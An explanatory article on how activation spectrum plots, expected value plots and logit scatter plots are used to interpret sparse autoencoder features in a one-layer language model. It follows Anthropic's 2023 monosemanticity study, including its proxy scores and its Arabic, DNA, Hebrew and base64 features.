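# Activation spectrum plots and logit scatter plots: how they show what a feature does in a language model

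## Features, logits and the one-layer model behind the plots

Researchers use activation spectrum plots and logit scatter plots to work out what a component inside a language model does. Both plots belong to mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network by splitting it into parts and finding out what each part computes. An activation spectrum plot is a histogram of how strongly one component responds across a large sample of text. Colours within each bar show how much of the bar's text comes from the context the component seems to detect, such as Arabic writing. A logit scatter plot compares two components. It has one point for each item in the model's vocabulary, and the point's coordinates show how much each component raises or lowers the model's score for that item.

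Both plots come from *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 paper in which Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic analyzed a one-layer language model. According to the paper's contribution statement, Chris Olah developed the activation spectrum plots, and Josh Batson developed the logit scatter plot and the analysis of how reliably a component responds when its context is present.

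### How a transformer arrives at a prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single bytes, and at each position in a text it estimates which token comes next. The model in the 2023 study is a transformer, the standard architecture for language models. The plots rely on the description of transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The model first looks up a vector for the token at each position. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output. An attention layer moves information between positions, so the vector at one word can reflect earlier words. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer then processes each position separately. Finally, the unembedding matrix converts the total into one number, called a logit, for each token in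 the vocabulary.

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. If $\ell_t$ is the logit of token $t$, its probability is

$$p_t = \frac{e^{\ell_t}}{\sum_s e^{\ell_s}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Adding the same constant to every logit changes nothing, so only the differences between logits count. A rise of 1 in a single token's logit multiplies that token's odds by about 2.7, wherever it started. A token at 20% goes to about 40%, which is a big change in the prediction. A token at one in a billion stays negligible.

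In the 2023 model the residual stream is 128 numbers wide. The MLP layer expands it to 512 numbers, replaces every negative number with zero (the ReLU operation) and maps the result back to 128. Each of the 512 numbers after the ReLU is the activation of one neuron.

### Neurons, polysemanticity and superposition

Most neurons are hard to interpret, although they look like the natural parts of a model to study. One neuron in the 2023 model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call a neuron that responds to several unrelated things polysemantic, and a unit that responds to one thing monosemantic. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, a larger model, and that these captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 neurons.

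The leading explanation is superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) proposed that a network can store more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction, with the directions not quite at right angles. The features then interfere, so one active feature looks like slight activity in several others. When each feature is rarely active, two are seldom active at the same time, and a nonlinearity such as ReLU can filter out the small errors. The paper demonstrated this with a network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. As the features became sparser, it began to store the others as well, with some overlap.

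Polysemanticity is the observation that one neuron serves several features, while superposition is the claim that a layer represents more features than it has neurons. Superposition implies polysemanticity, because some neurons must then serve several features, but polysemanticity can also occur without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example in which a model has one neuron that can only be on or off, and must predict the next token in four equally likely contexts, A, B, C and D, each with a different correct token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model gets A right and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. The polysemantic neuron therefore gives a lower loss, even though there is no superposition. They also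 trained models whose neurons mostly fired one at a time, and found that the neurons were still polysemantic. This persuaded them to stop trying to build models whose neurons each serve one feature, and instead to decompose the activations of an ordinary model after training.

### The sparse autoencoder

Their tool for this was a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, simple network that learns to rebuild the 512 neuron activations $\mathbf{x}$ from a longer list of numbers $\mathbf{f}$, nearly all of them zero on any given token:

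$$\mathbf{f} = \text{ReLU}(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{b}_d, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \text{mean}\,\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i |f_i|$$

The encoder, with weights $W_e$, computes the feature activations $f_i$. The decoder, with weights $W_d$, multiplies each activation by its feature's direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ (a column of $W_d$ with length one) and adds up the results. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ has one term for reconstruction error and another, scaled by $\lambda$, that penalises total activation and so pushes most features to zero. A feature is a direction in the space of neuron activations, together with a number for each token that measures how active the feature is. Learning such a set of directions is called dictionary learning, and the set is called a dictionary.

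The encoder determines when a feature is active, and the decoder determines what the feature contributes when it is. They have separate weights, which diverge in training. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher whose replication on another one-layer model appears as a comment on the paper, found a median cosine similarity of 0.5 between a feature's encoder and decoder weights (1 would mean the same direction). A description of when a feature fires therefore leaves out what it contributes, as well as how that contribution affects the rest of the model.

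Researchers also choose how many features to learn, which affects what they find. With 512 features, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64, a way of writing binary data in letters and digits. With 4,096, they found three, which split what the single feature had covered. The researchers took no position on whether models are really made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

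### The 2023 models and their notation

Two one-layer transformers, A and B, were trained on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public text collection. They differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights. SAEs of several sizes, from 512 to 131,072 features, were then trained for both models, with about 8 billion activation vectors for each. The detailed analysis covers model A, with model B used mainly to check whether the same features appear in both.

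The label A/1/3450 means model A, dictionary run 1, feature 3450, which is a feature for Arabic script. Labels for neurons have the word "neurons" in place of the run number, as in A/neurons/489. Most of the analysis concerns A/1, a dictionary of 4,096 features, eight for every neuron. Of these, 168 never fired on a sample of 100 million tokens, and another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million. The paper's wider statistics exclude both groups. Replacing the MLP's activations with A/1's reconstruction preserves 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer provides. The dictionary therefore misses some of what the layer does, and plots of A/1 features can't show what is missing.

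### Why one layer matters

In a one-layer transformer, only fixed matrices and one normalisation step lie between the MLP layer and the logits. The decoder expresses the neuron activations as a sum of features, the MLP's output matrix maps that sum into the residual stream, and the unembedding converts the result into logits. Multiplying these matrices together gives each feature a fixed set of logit weights, one per vocabulary token. Each weight is the estimated change in that token's logit for one unit of the feature's activation. The effect is nearly linear rather than exactly linear because the normalisation step (layer norm) rescales the whole vector by an amount that depends on everything else in it.

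The push is still only one term in a sum. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* illustrates this with a later one-layer model that has no layer norm, so the sum is exact. Given the letters of ACETYLCHOLINE up to "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". The highest-scoring token is " Mrs" on the direct path from the current token, "ely" on the attention path and "ATION" on the MLP path. "E" has the highest total because all three paths score it fairly high. An accurate list of the tokens that one component raises most can therefore omit the token the model predicts. Some of the weights may also be interference weights, which are useless or harmful by-products of packing many components into few dimensions.

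In a deeper model, later layers also transform a feature's output, so the feature's direct effect on the logits may be a small part of its total effect. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that the one-layer model's near-linearity makes the analysis easier but the results less likely to hold in multilayer models. They do point to other groups who had already found interpretable features in multilayer models.

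### When a feature fires and what it changes

An account of a feature has to cover both the text on which it is active and how its activity changes the model's predictions. Sometimes the two coincide, as with a base64 feature that fires on base64 strings and raises the probability of more base64. Often they differ, as with the feature A/0/341, which fires most strongly on "the" in mathematical prose and raises the probability of words such as "denominator".

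Evidence about when a feature fires cannot replace evidence about its effect, because the SAE is trained only on the activations of the MLP layer and on nothing downstream of them. Text has structure of its own, and some of it survives into those activations whether or not the model uses it. An SAE could therefore find a neat "Arabic" direction that merely reflects the presence of Arabic in the training data. A sensible downstream effect is strong evidence that the model uses the feature, since the SAE's training did nothing to produce that effect.

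Work on larger models suggests that the gap occurs in practice. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave two scores to each of several thousand features in two sizes of Gemma-2, an open model from Google. Both scores use the 20 tokens with the highest logits when the unembedding acts directly on the feature's decoder direction. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear in that list. For the output score, they turned the feature up on a neutral prompt and measured how much the model's probability for the listed tokens rose. In the first half of the layers, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. In the last third the pattern reversed, and few features scored high on both.

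One feature that fires on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Its weights also favoured "primary", but turning it up barely made the model more likely to produce the word, so in a deep model even a feature's weights can be a poor guide to its effects. The input score is a flawed measure of firing, though, because it is higher for features that fire on the same tokens they favour. A feature like A/0/341 would score low even though it fires in a clear context. This definition is part of the reason few features score high on both measures.

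Some features have a role that neither question reveals. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) describes features that steer attention by changing what a position attends to, or how strongly later positions attend to it, without matching any recognisable token in the input or output. MLP features in a one-layer model can't do this, because the only attention layer comes before the MLP. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) adds that some features keep the same function across contexts while the information involved varies, such as one that fires on every token after a punctuation mark. It concludes that a causal claim requires changing the feature and measuring the effect. The 2023 study did this as well as making its plots.

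### Five claims about each feature

For each feature that they examined closely, Bricken and colleagues tried to establish five claims. Each draws on different evidence.

| Claim | What has to be true | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | When the feature is active, the context is usually present | Activation spectrum plot |
| Sensitivity | When the context is present, the feature is usually active | Correlation between the feature's activations and a score for the context |
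| Downstream effect | The feature changes predictions in a way that fits the context | Logit weights, and experiments that switch the feature off or hold it at a high value |
| Not a neuron | No single neuron does the same job | Scatter plots against the most similar neuron, and that neuron's own activation spectrum plot |
| Universality | Dictionary learning on another model finds a similar feature | Scatter plots against the closest feature from model B, and that feature's activation spectrum plot |

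The activation spectrum plot mainly provides evidence about a feature's specificity. It provides much less evidence about sensitivity, because a token that the feature missed has an activation of zero and adds nothing to the bars above zero. It provides no evidence about downstream effects, because it uses only the activations and the text.

The logit scatter plot is mainly a tool for comparison, and it is most useful for assessing the last two claims. Each axis also shows one unit's logit weights, so the plot gives some evidence about downstream effect. A companion scatter plot compares activations token by token, and a pair of features can look more similar in one plot than in the other.

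The team cared most about specificity, because a feature that fires only in one rare context cannot be polysemantic in the usual way. To test specificity, they needed a proxy, a score computed from the text alone that estimates how likely the text is to come from that context. They analysed four features in detail, for Arabic script, DNA sequences, base64 and Hebrew, and acknowledged that they had cherry-picked these because a short program can recognise each context from its characters. Nobody has an easy formula for recognising text about fantasy games, for example.

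## Activation histograms coloured by a computed proxy

Reading only the passages on which a feature fires most strongly is a quick way to guess what it detects, but can mislead. Bricken and colleagues point out that many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic when judged only by their top examples, and that the other meanings appear among the weaker activations. They saw this as a weakness of their own earlier work. An activation spectrum plot covers the whole range, from barely active to the maximum. That range contains too many tokens for a person to read, so a program has to label them, and the plot's accuracy depends on those labels.

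### Building the plot

To make a histogram for A/1/3450, the Arabic script feature, researchers run the transformer and the SAE over a large sample of text and record the feature's activation on every token. They set aside the tokens where the activation is zero, which is nearly all of them, and sort the rest into narrow bins by activation. The height of each bar shows how many tokens are in that bin.

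A separate program computes each token's proxy score without access to the feature's activations. Labels taken from the feature's own examples would agree with the feature whatever it detected. The plot then divides each bar into colours according to its tokens' scores. In the published plots, blue marks a low score, so a bar with a lot of blue holds many tokens that don't seem to come from the hypothesised context.

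### How the proxy scores a string

The score is a log-likelihood ratio. For a string of tokens $s$,

$$\text{proxy}(s) = \log\frac{P(s\mid\text{context})}{P(s)}$$

The numerator is the probability of seeing $s$ in text that comes from the context, and the denominator is its probability in the training data as a whole. A positive score means the string is more likely in the context than in general. With natural logarithms, the score is in nats, and each additional nat multiplies the ratio by about 2.7. Bricken and colleagues chose this form because they expected training to make useful features track log-likelihoods, since features add to the logits, which are on a logarithmic scale.

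For the denominator they used the simplest available model of text, the unigram model, which treats tokens as independent draws:

$$P(s) = \prod_{t\in s} p(t)$$

Here $p(t)$ is the overall frequency of token $t$.

The numerator depends on the context. For DNA, it is the probability of the string assuming random letters A, T, C and G, each with probability 1/4. For base64, it assumes random characters from the 64 permitted ones (upper- and lower-case letters, digits, "+" and "/"), each with probability 1/64. Any other character is given a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, so that a forbidden character makes the string very unlikely but not impossible.

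A worked example shows how the pieces combine. Suppose that the text contains AGTGCC, that the model splits it into the tokens AGT and GCC, and that each token has a frequency of one in a million (an invented figure). Six DNA letters have probability (1/4)⁶, and the two tokens have a unigram probability of 10⁻¹², so

$$\text{proxy} = 6\ln\tfrac14 - 2\ln 10^{-6} \approx -8.3 + 27.6 = +19.3$$

The string is about 240 million times as likely under the DNA model as under the unigram model.

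If a space separates the triplets, the second token becomes " GCC". The paper doesn't state a floor for DNA, so this example uses the one for base64. With the same invented frequencies, the space contributes $\ln 10^{-10} \approx -23.0$, and the total falls to about −3.7. A biologist would read the same sequence in both strings, but the proxy now counts the second as evidence against DNA.

A long unbroken run can offset one such penalty. Under the same assumptions, another three-letter token in front of AGT, with no space between them, adds 9.7 and brings the score back to about +5.9. But if every triplet has a space before it, each further triplet lowers the score by another 13.4.

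### Why a lone CAT is a problem

Short tokens cause a different error. The token CAT consists entirely of DNA letters, and with an invented frequency of one in a million it scores about +9.7 by itself. The exact frequency hardly matters. Any particular sequence of three DNA letters has probability 1/64, so such a token scores above zero unless it makes up more than 1.6% of all text, which practically no three-letter token does. But CAT also occurs in capitalised English. If a tokenizer splits ALLOCATION into ALLO, CAT and ION, the middle token looks like DNA.

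To prevent this, Bricken and colleagues always evaluated the DNA proxy on at least two tokens. The string ALLO + CAT contains three forbidden letters (L, L and O) and scores about −47.

A feature may respond partly to text before the current token. The Arabic feature, for instance, could fire more strongly towards the end of a long Arabic passage. The current token doesn't determine how much of that earlier text to score, so the proxy is the highest score among strings of different lengths that end at that token. If AGT and GCC follow an English word of six lower-case letters, including that word would lower the score by about 124, so the highest-scoring string leaves it out. Inside a long DNA sequence, the highest-scoring string includes as much of the sequence as possible, and the score rises by almost ten with each new token.

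### Scripts and Unicode blocks

A random-character model would be a poor description of Arabic, which has words and grammar. The script makes it easy to recognise, however, because Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, keeps Arabic characters in a few blocks of their own. A program can therefore estimate $P(\text{Arabic}\mid s)$, the probability that a given string is Arabic, much more easily than the reverse. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

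$$P(s\mid\text{Arabic}) = \frac{P(\text{Arabic}\mid s)\,P(s)}{P(\text{Arabic})}$$

After division by $P(s)$, the unigram term cancels, and the proxy becomes

$$\log\frac{P(\text{Arabic}\mid s)}{P(\text{Arabic})}$$

Bricken and colleagues set $P(\text{Arabic}\mid s)$ to 1 if every character in the string comes from an Arabic block, and to 10⁻¹⁰ otherwise. They estimated $P(\text{Arabic})$ by applying the same rule to a random sample of the data. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens. Using that figure for $P(\text{Arabic})$, a pure Arabic string scores about +6.6 and any other string about −16.4. The script proxies use the same formula as the DNA proxy but, unlike it, give scores that do not grow with length, so a single Arabic letter and a whole Arabic sentence score the same.

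The tokenizer often splits an Arabic character into two one-byte tokens. For example, ث becomes `\xd8` followed by `\xab`. A single byte doesn't belong to any Unicode block, so the researchers sampled random occurrences of each such token and measured how often it was part of the relevant script.

The proxy wrongly labels a comma or space that Arabic shares with other scripts as non-Arabic, even in the middle of an Arabic paragraph. The shared character counts as non-Arabic, and every string that ends in it contains it. The next Arabic letter scores +6.6 again because the maximum is taken over a set of strings that includes that letter alone.

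### What a score above zero means

For some measurements, the researchers counted a proxy score above zero as a yes and any other score as a no. A score above zero means only that the string is more typical of the context than of text in general, so a string can score above zero even if it probably comes from somewhere else. For example, a byte that belongs to Arabic in only 1% of its uses would still score about +2, because 1% is well above the base rate of 0.13%.

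The DNA score also doesn't convert into a probability. If DNA made up one token in 100,000, taking the +19.3 above literally would make the probability that AGTGCC is DNA about 2,400, but a probability can't exceed 1. The error comes from the unigram model. DNA tokens occur next to each other far more often than they would if tokens were drawn independently, so multiplying their frequencies makes $P(s)$ much too small. The proxy still works for sorting tokens, because the DNA scores fall into two well-separated groups and the cut-off at zero lies between them. Bricken and colleagues said they used only the sign because of this two-group pattern.

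### Counting tokens and comparing shares

The coloured histogram comes in two versions. In the stacked version, bar heights are counts, so a reader can see how many tokens fall at each activation level and roughly how many of them belong to the context. But strong activations are often rare, so their bars may be too short for the colours to be visible, even though these activations have the largest effects.

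The normalised version stretches every bar to the same height, so the colours show the percentage of tokens at each activation level for which the context is present. This makes rare strong activations as easy to read as common weak ones. However, the plot no longer shows how many tokens each bar represents, so a bar of a single colour may represent ten tokens or ten thousand.

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* criticises a similar omission in the feature browser for Anthropic's follow-up work on a larger model. The browser shows examples from evenly spaced activation intervals but not the share of activations in each interval. The critique proposes labels such as "0.4% of activations", since an interpretation that fits only the top examples may leave out most of what a feature responds to. Similar labels would also help on a normalised spectrum plot, and printing the stacked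 version beside it gives much the same information.

### Weighting by activation

Neither version shows how much the activations at each level contribute to the model's output. Each token counts once, however strongly the feature fires on it, but the feature changes the logits about eight times as much at activation 8 as at activation 1.

The expected value plot corrects for this by weighting each token by its activation. If $p(a)$ is the share of tokens with activation $a$, a bar of height $p(a)$ in the ordinary histogram has height $a\,p(a)$ in the expected value plot. The plot is named for the sum of these bars, which is the feature's average activation, or expected value.

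Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 tokens. Its activation is 1 on 500 of them, and 25% of these come from the context. Its activation is 8 on the other 500, and 98% of these come from the context.

| | Tokens | In context | Total activation | Activation in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation 1 | 500 | 125 | 500 | 125 |
| Activation 8 | 500 | 490 | 4,000 | 3,920 |
| All | 1,000 | 615 (61.5%) | 4,500 | 4,045 (89.9%) |

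More than a third of the tokens that activate this feature come from outside the context, so by count it looks only moderately specific. But those tokens supply only about a tenth of its total activation.

Bricken and colleagues took the expected value plot from Cammarata and colleagues, who used it in 2020 to study curve-detecting neurons in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model. One of the researchers labelled more than 800 images by hand as curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way or unrelated images, without seeing the neuron's activations. When the neuron fired strongly, the image nearly always showed a curve. But the neuron fired on only 11% of inputs, mostly weakly, and strong activations were so rare that they were invisible in a plot of raw frequencies. The strong activations alone therefore didn't show that curves had much to do with the neuron's ordinary behaviour.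 When inputs were weighted by activation, as in the expected value plot, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total.

That figure is well below 100%, partly because some labels were wrong. Checking what had excited the neuron in the "unrelated" images revealed that many contained faint curves the labeller had missed. The language-model study had the same problem with its computed labels.

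Weighting by activation assumes that a feature's effects grow in proportion to its activation, as they nearly do in a one-layer model. For deeper models, Bricken and colleagues give heuristic reasons to expect larger activations to have larger effects, but acknowledge that they have no conclusive argument. The plot also can't show which of two features has the larger effect, because features with the same activation may have very different logit weights.

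### Measuring sensitivity with a correlation

The histograms give little evidence about sensitivity, so Bricken and colleagues also computed the Pearson correlation between the feature's activation and the proxy, over about 40 million tokens in the Arabic case. They describe it as a joint measure of specificity and sensitivity that also takes magnitude into account. (Statisticians usually call specificity in this sense precision, and sensitivity recall.)

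| Context | Feature | Model of the context | Correlation with proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA | A/1/2937 | Random string of A, T, C and G | 0.80 |
| Arabic script | A/1/3450 | Unicode blocks | 0.74 |
| Hebrew | A/1/416 | Unicode blocks | 0.55 |
| Base64 | A/1/2357 | Random string of 64 characters | 0.38 |

A little algebra helps with reading these numbers. If the feature were simply on or off, and both the feature and the context were rare, the correlation would be approximately

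$$r \approx \sqrt{\text{specificity}\times\text{sensitivity}}$$

The correlation is therefore high only if specificity and sensitivity are both high, and a low value of either can bring it down. A feature with a specificity of 0.9 and a sensitivity of 0.16 would have a correlation of 0.38, the same as the base64 feature.

Activations vary in strength, which lowers the correlation even for a perfect detector. If a feature fired on every Arabic token and nothing else, with a strength of 1 on half of them and 9 on the other half, its correlation with a yes-or-no proxy would be only about 0.78. By that standard, the Arabic feature's 0.74 is a strong result. Variation in strength can also help the correlation, because weak false alarms lower it less than strong ones would. The figures in the table are rough indicators of agreement with the proxy, and a disagreement may come from an error in the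 proxy.

### Arabic script: a specific feature with helpers

Feature A/1/3450 fires on Arabic, Farsi and Urdu, which all use the Arabic script. Text in this script makes up 0.13% of the training data but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, a share more than 600 times as large. This share rises from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% when its activation is above 5.

Arabic script makes up 25% of the weakest activations, almost 200 times the 0.13% expected if the feature had nothing to do with Arabic. Since 81% of all active tokens are Arabic, bars with only 25% Arabic can hold at most about a quarter of them. These bars make up an even smaller part of the expected value plot, where most of the feature's total activation comes from Arabic script.

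The feature's sensitivity is weaker. If we treat the feature as simply on or off, we can roughly estimate its sensitivity at about two thirds from a specificity of 0.81 and a correlation of 0.74. Bricken and colleagues could explain several of the misses. In a random set of examples, the feature failed to fire on five occurrences of the prefix "ال" (*al-*, the Arabic equivalent of "the"), but another feature, A/1/3134, fired in exactly those places. When the tokenizer splits a character in two, A/1/3450 typically fires only on the final token, and A/1/3399 fires on the first.

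Several features each cover part of the Arabic script, so the tokens that the feature under study misses don't show a gap in the dictionary. This feature responds to a narrower set of tokens than "Arabic script" suggests, something like "the last token of an Arabic-script character, except in certain common prefixes". The proxy doesn't test that description, because it also scores the first half of a character and the prefix as Arabic.

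*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* treats this kind of mismatch as a reason to separate the criteria that researchers use, such as firing on a coherent set of inputs and reliably detecting a particular concept. The same unit can meet one of these and fail the other. A/1/3450 does well on coherence, but detecting Arabic script reliably also requires neighbouring features. Coherence matters more if the worry is polysemanticity, but someone who wanted to use the feature to flag Arabic text would care at least as much about reliable detection.

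The plot can also show that a unit is not specific to the concept the proxy measures. For the neuron whose activations correlate best with A/1/3450, the coloured histogram shows a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic is only a small part of it. DNA is a similarly small part of the histogram for the neuron that correlates best with the DNA feature.

### DNA: a feature broader than its proxy

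The DNA feature, A/1/2937, has the highest correlation of the four. All ten random examples with an activation above 6 were DNA sequences. At lower activations, the bars contain a lot of blue, so the feature was active on tokens the proxy did not classify as DNA. A reader who treated the proxy as ground truth would conclude that the feature is only moderately specific.

Bricken and colleagues checked by reading random examples at four activation levels, one of them zero, and separated the cases in which the proxy fired from those in which it didn't. Where the feature fired and the proxy did not, all but two of the examples indicated DNA. The proxy missed them because the text fell outside its strict alphabet, as in the spaced triplets TGG AGT. The worked example above shows why a single space is enough to cause a miss, and punctuation and missing bases have the same effect.

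The feature and the proxy disagree on the string 5'-TCT, where the feature fires on the characters '- before any base has appeared. In this notation, those characters indicate that DNA comes next. The proxy counts this as a false alarm because it checks only whether the current string looks like DNA. But when the researchers switched the feature off, the model's predictions of the following letters got worse, which shows that the feature is useful on those tokens. Since a language model is meant to predict the next token, it makes sense for its features to respond to signs of what is coming as well as to what is already there.

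In another case, the proxy fired but the feature did not. The text was DNA, and the feature began to fire on the next token. It often fails to fire on the first few tokens of a DNA sequence, though by the end of a long one it is the only active feature. This is a small failure of sensitivity, but an understandable one, since the first few letters could also turn out to be an abbreviation or a capitalised word.

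Most of the disagreement between the DNA feature and its proxy therefore comes from errors in the proxy, so the correlation of 0.8 probably understates how well the feature tracks DNA. The evidence is a small set of examples that the researchers read themselves, not a corrected score over the full 40 million tokens.

### Hebrew: errors on both sides

For A/1/416, the strong activations are mostly Hebrew, with some blue even at the top of the range. Much of this blue seems to be whitespace and punctuation, which the proxy wrongly rejects because other scripts use the same characters.

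At low activation levels, the feature also responds to text that isn't Hebrew, especially other languages with their own Unicode scripts. A better proxy would still label these tokens as non-Hebrew.

Some of the missing sensitivity has a similar explanation to that in Arabic. Most characters in the basic Hebrew block begin with the byte `\xd7`, and a companion feature, A/1/1016, fires on that byte and predicts the bytes that could complete the character. If the companion fires in place of the main feature on the first half of many characters, a proxy that accepts both halves will produce many misses. Bricken and colleagues suggest that this partly explains the correlation of 0.55, but they don't measure how much.

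### Base64: a proxy that accepts too much

The base64 feature's activations have a correlation of only 0.38 with the proxy, which is not a good test for base64. The coloured histogram still shows that the feature is quite specific, and the random examples at each activation level support this. The low correlation must therefore come mostly from tokens that the proxy counts as base64 but that do not activate the feature.

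Bricken and colleagues mainly blame the proxy for being too broad. Hexadecimal strings, which write numbers with the digits 0 to 9 and the letters A to F, use only characters that base64 also permits. If "3F" and "A9" are tokens with a frequency of one in a million each, the pair scores about +11, because four base64 characters have probability (1/64)⁴. At the same token frequencies, AGT followed by GCC scores +2.7. The formula compares a string's probability as base64 with its probability in average text, and almost any run of short, rare tokens made of letters and digits is more probable as random characters than as average text.

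The model has a separate feature, A/1/3817, that predicts hexadecimal strings. When A/1/2357 is inactive on these strings, it is working as a base64 feature should, but this lowers its correlation with the proxy. A better proxy would compare base64 with the closest alternatives, such as hexadecimal, as well as with text in general.

Part of the gap still comes from the feature itself, which doesn't fire on certain single digits inside real base64 strings. Another base64 feature fires on those digits instead.

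### What weak activations might be

The lower end of the spectrum is the hardest part to interpret in all four cases. Proxy error accounts for much of this difficulty in DNA and some of it in the two scripts, but other causes are also possible.

Weak activations outside the context may occur because dictionary learning found a direction slightly different from the one the model uses. Bricken and colleagues raise this possibility when they note that weaker activations fit their interpretations less well than strong ones. A feature at a slight angle to the ideal one would behave inconsistently at low activations. Suppose the learned direction is tilted by 10 degrees towards an unrelated feature. When the intended feature is active at 8, the learned one activates at about 7.9, so strong activations look almost perfect. When only the unrelated feature is active at 8, the learned one activates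 at about 1.4, so it is weakly active on text that has nothing to do with the context.

A second possible explanation is interference in the model itself, since under superposition reading any one feature may pick up traces of others. Languages could plausibly share space because a passage is rarely in two of them at once. The Hebrew feature's weak response to other scripts would fit this explanation, but it would fit a tilted direction equally well.

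Weak activity may also be a correct response to weak evidence. Some bytes occur in several scripts, and some strings of capitals might or might not be DNA. Bricken and colleagues observe that activation levels seem to correspond to intensity or confidence, as they would if features tracked log-likelihoods. The Arabic figures are compatible with this. The odds of Arabic script are about 250 times the base odds at the weakest activations, and almost 40,000 times the base odds at activations above 5. If so, a bar that is 25% Arabic is what we should expect from a graded detector when the evidence is ambiguous.

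For Arabic, the closest matching feature in model B, B/1/1334, is more specific than A/1/3450 when its activation is between 0 and 1. The researchers used the same kind of proxy for both features, so the proxy's mistakes alone are unlikely to explain the difference. The cause is probably the transformer or the dictionary, but we can't tell which from this comparison because models A and B differ in both.

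Bricken and colleagues do not claim that their features are completely monosemantic, and they allow that the low activations may contain undetected polysemanticity. How much this matters depends on what one wants from a feature. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues argue that counting the concepts that activate a unit is too coarse, because a neuron that responds to several concepts at clearly different strengths might still count as monosemantic. They therefore use a Jensen–Shannon measure to score how well a unit's activation distributions for different concepts separate. The score rises as the distributions overlap less.

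A feature that fired at around 1 on Russian and around 8 on Arabic would do well on such a score, because an observer could separate the two with a threshold of 4. The one-layer model applies no such threshold after the feature. It multiplies every activation by the same logit weights, so the weak response to Russian still raises the logits of Arabic tokens, by about an eighth as much.

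## Judging features when no proxy can be computed

Bricken and colleagues mention text about fantasy games as a hard case. It uses the same letters and mostly the same words as other English, so a list of permitted characters can't pick it out. A person or another language model has to read the text and judge whether it fits a written description of the feature, which takes the place of the formula.

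A rater can judge only hundreds or thousands of passages, whereas a program can score millions of tokens. A rater's errors are also harder to trace. Anyone who reads the DNA proxy's formula can see why a space makes it fail, but there is no formula to check when a language model misjudges a passage.

The description also depends on the feature, because it comes from the feature's own examples and so will fit some of them. Researchers can reduce this circularity by testing the description on new text or by not using one.

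### Blinded ratings across the activation range

The 2023 team trusted human judgement more than any metric they had. Adam Jermyn, one of the paper's authors, rated a random set of features and neurons blind. He rated samples from each unit's whole activation range, because a mixed unit can look single-purpose in its top examples. The team divided the range from zero to the unit's maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled evenly from them, since a random sample of active tokens would have contained very few strong activations.

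Jermyn formed one interpretation of each unit from all its intervals and from the tokens whose logits it raised most. He then scored individual intervals against that interpretation, using a rubric that he and Nick Turner had written.

| Question in the rubric | Points |
|---|---|
| How confident is the rater in the interpretation? | 0–3 |
| How well do the strongly activating tokens fit it? | 0–5 |
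| How well do the tokens with raised logits fit it? | 0–3 |
| If some raised tokens don't fit, do their effects differ clearly in size from those that do? | 0–1 |
| How specific is the interpretation? | 0–3 |

The maximum score is 14 rather than 15 because a unit with full marks for its raised tokens has no misfits, so it can't earn credit on the next question. A unit earns that credit if all its misfits have small weights, as they might if those weights were interference.

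Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median score was 12 for feature intervals and 0 for neurons, where 0 means he couldn't form a hypothesis. The team considered scores above 8 quite interpretable, though they called this threshold very subjective. Intervals with stronger activations fitted the interpretations better than those with weaker ones, so the pattern in the four features with proxies seems to be general.

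The gap between 12 and 0 is too large to come from a few generous scores. The absolute scores are less reliable because they come from a single rater who worked on the project, and it is unknown how closely another rater would agree.

The total also measures a feature's effects less well than it might seem to. A feature whose raised tokens made no sense could still score 11, well above the team's threshold. The score for how well the raised tokens fitted the interpretation was also biased upward, because Jermyn had used those tokens to form the interpretation.

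### Descriptions written and tested by a language model

To cover more features, the team automated the process by adapting a method that Bills and colleagues had introduced for neurons. For each feature, they gave Claude 2, a language model from Anthropic, 49 short examples, including strong and weak activations, random text, and passages where the tokens that activate the feature most strongly appeared in other contexts. Claude then wrote a short description of the feature. In a separate conversation, they gave Claude the description but none of the feature's true activations, and asked it to predict the activation of every token in 60 new examples of nine tokens each.

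The score is the Spearman correlation between the 540 predictions and the true activations. It compares rankings, so Claude doesn't have to predict the sizes correctly. Twenty of the 60 examples again showed the tokens that most strongly activate the feature, out of context. If a feature fires on "the" only in writing about machine learning, the description "the word 'the'" would lead Claude to predict activations that don't occur in these examples, which would lower the score. Features scored much better than neurons.

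The score depends heavily on the test text. Bills and colleagues used top-activating examples mixed with random text. For a feature that is almost always off, this only tests whether the description distinguishes strong activations from none. Bricken and colleagues instead took half of their examples from across the activation range, but this made active tokens far more common than they are in ordinary text.

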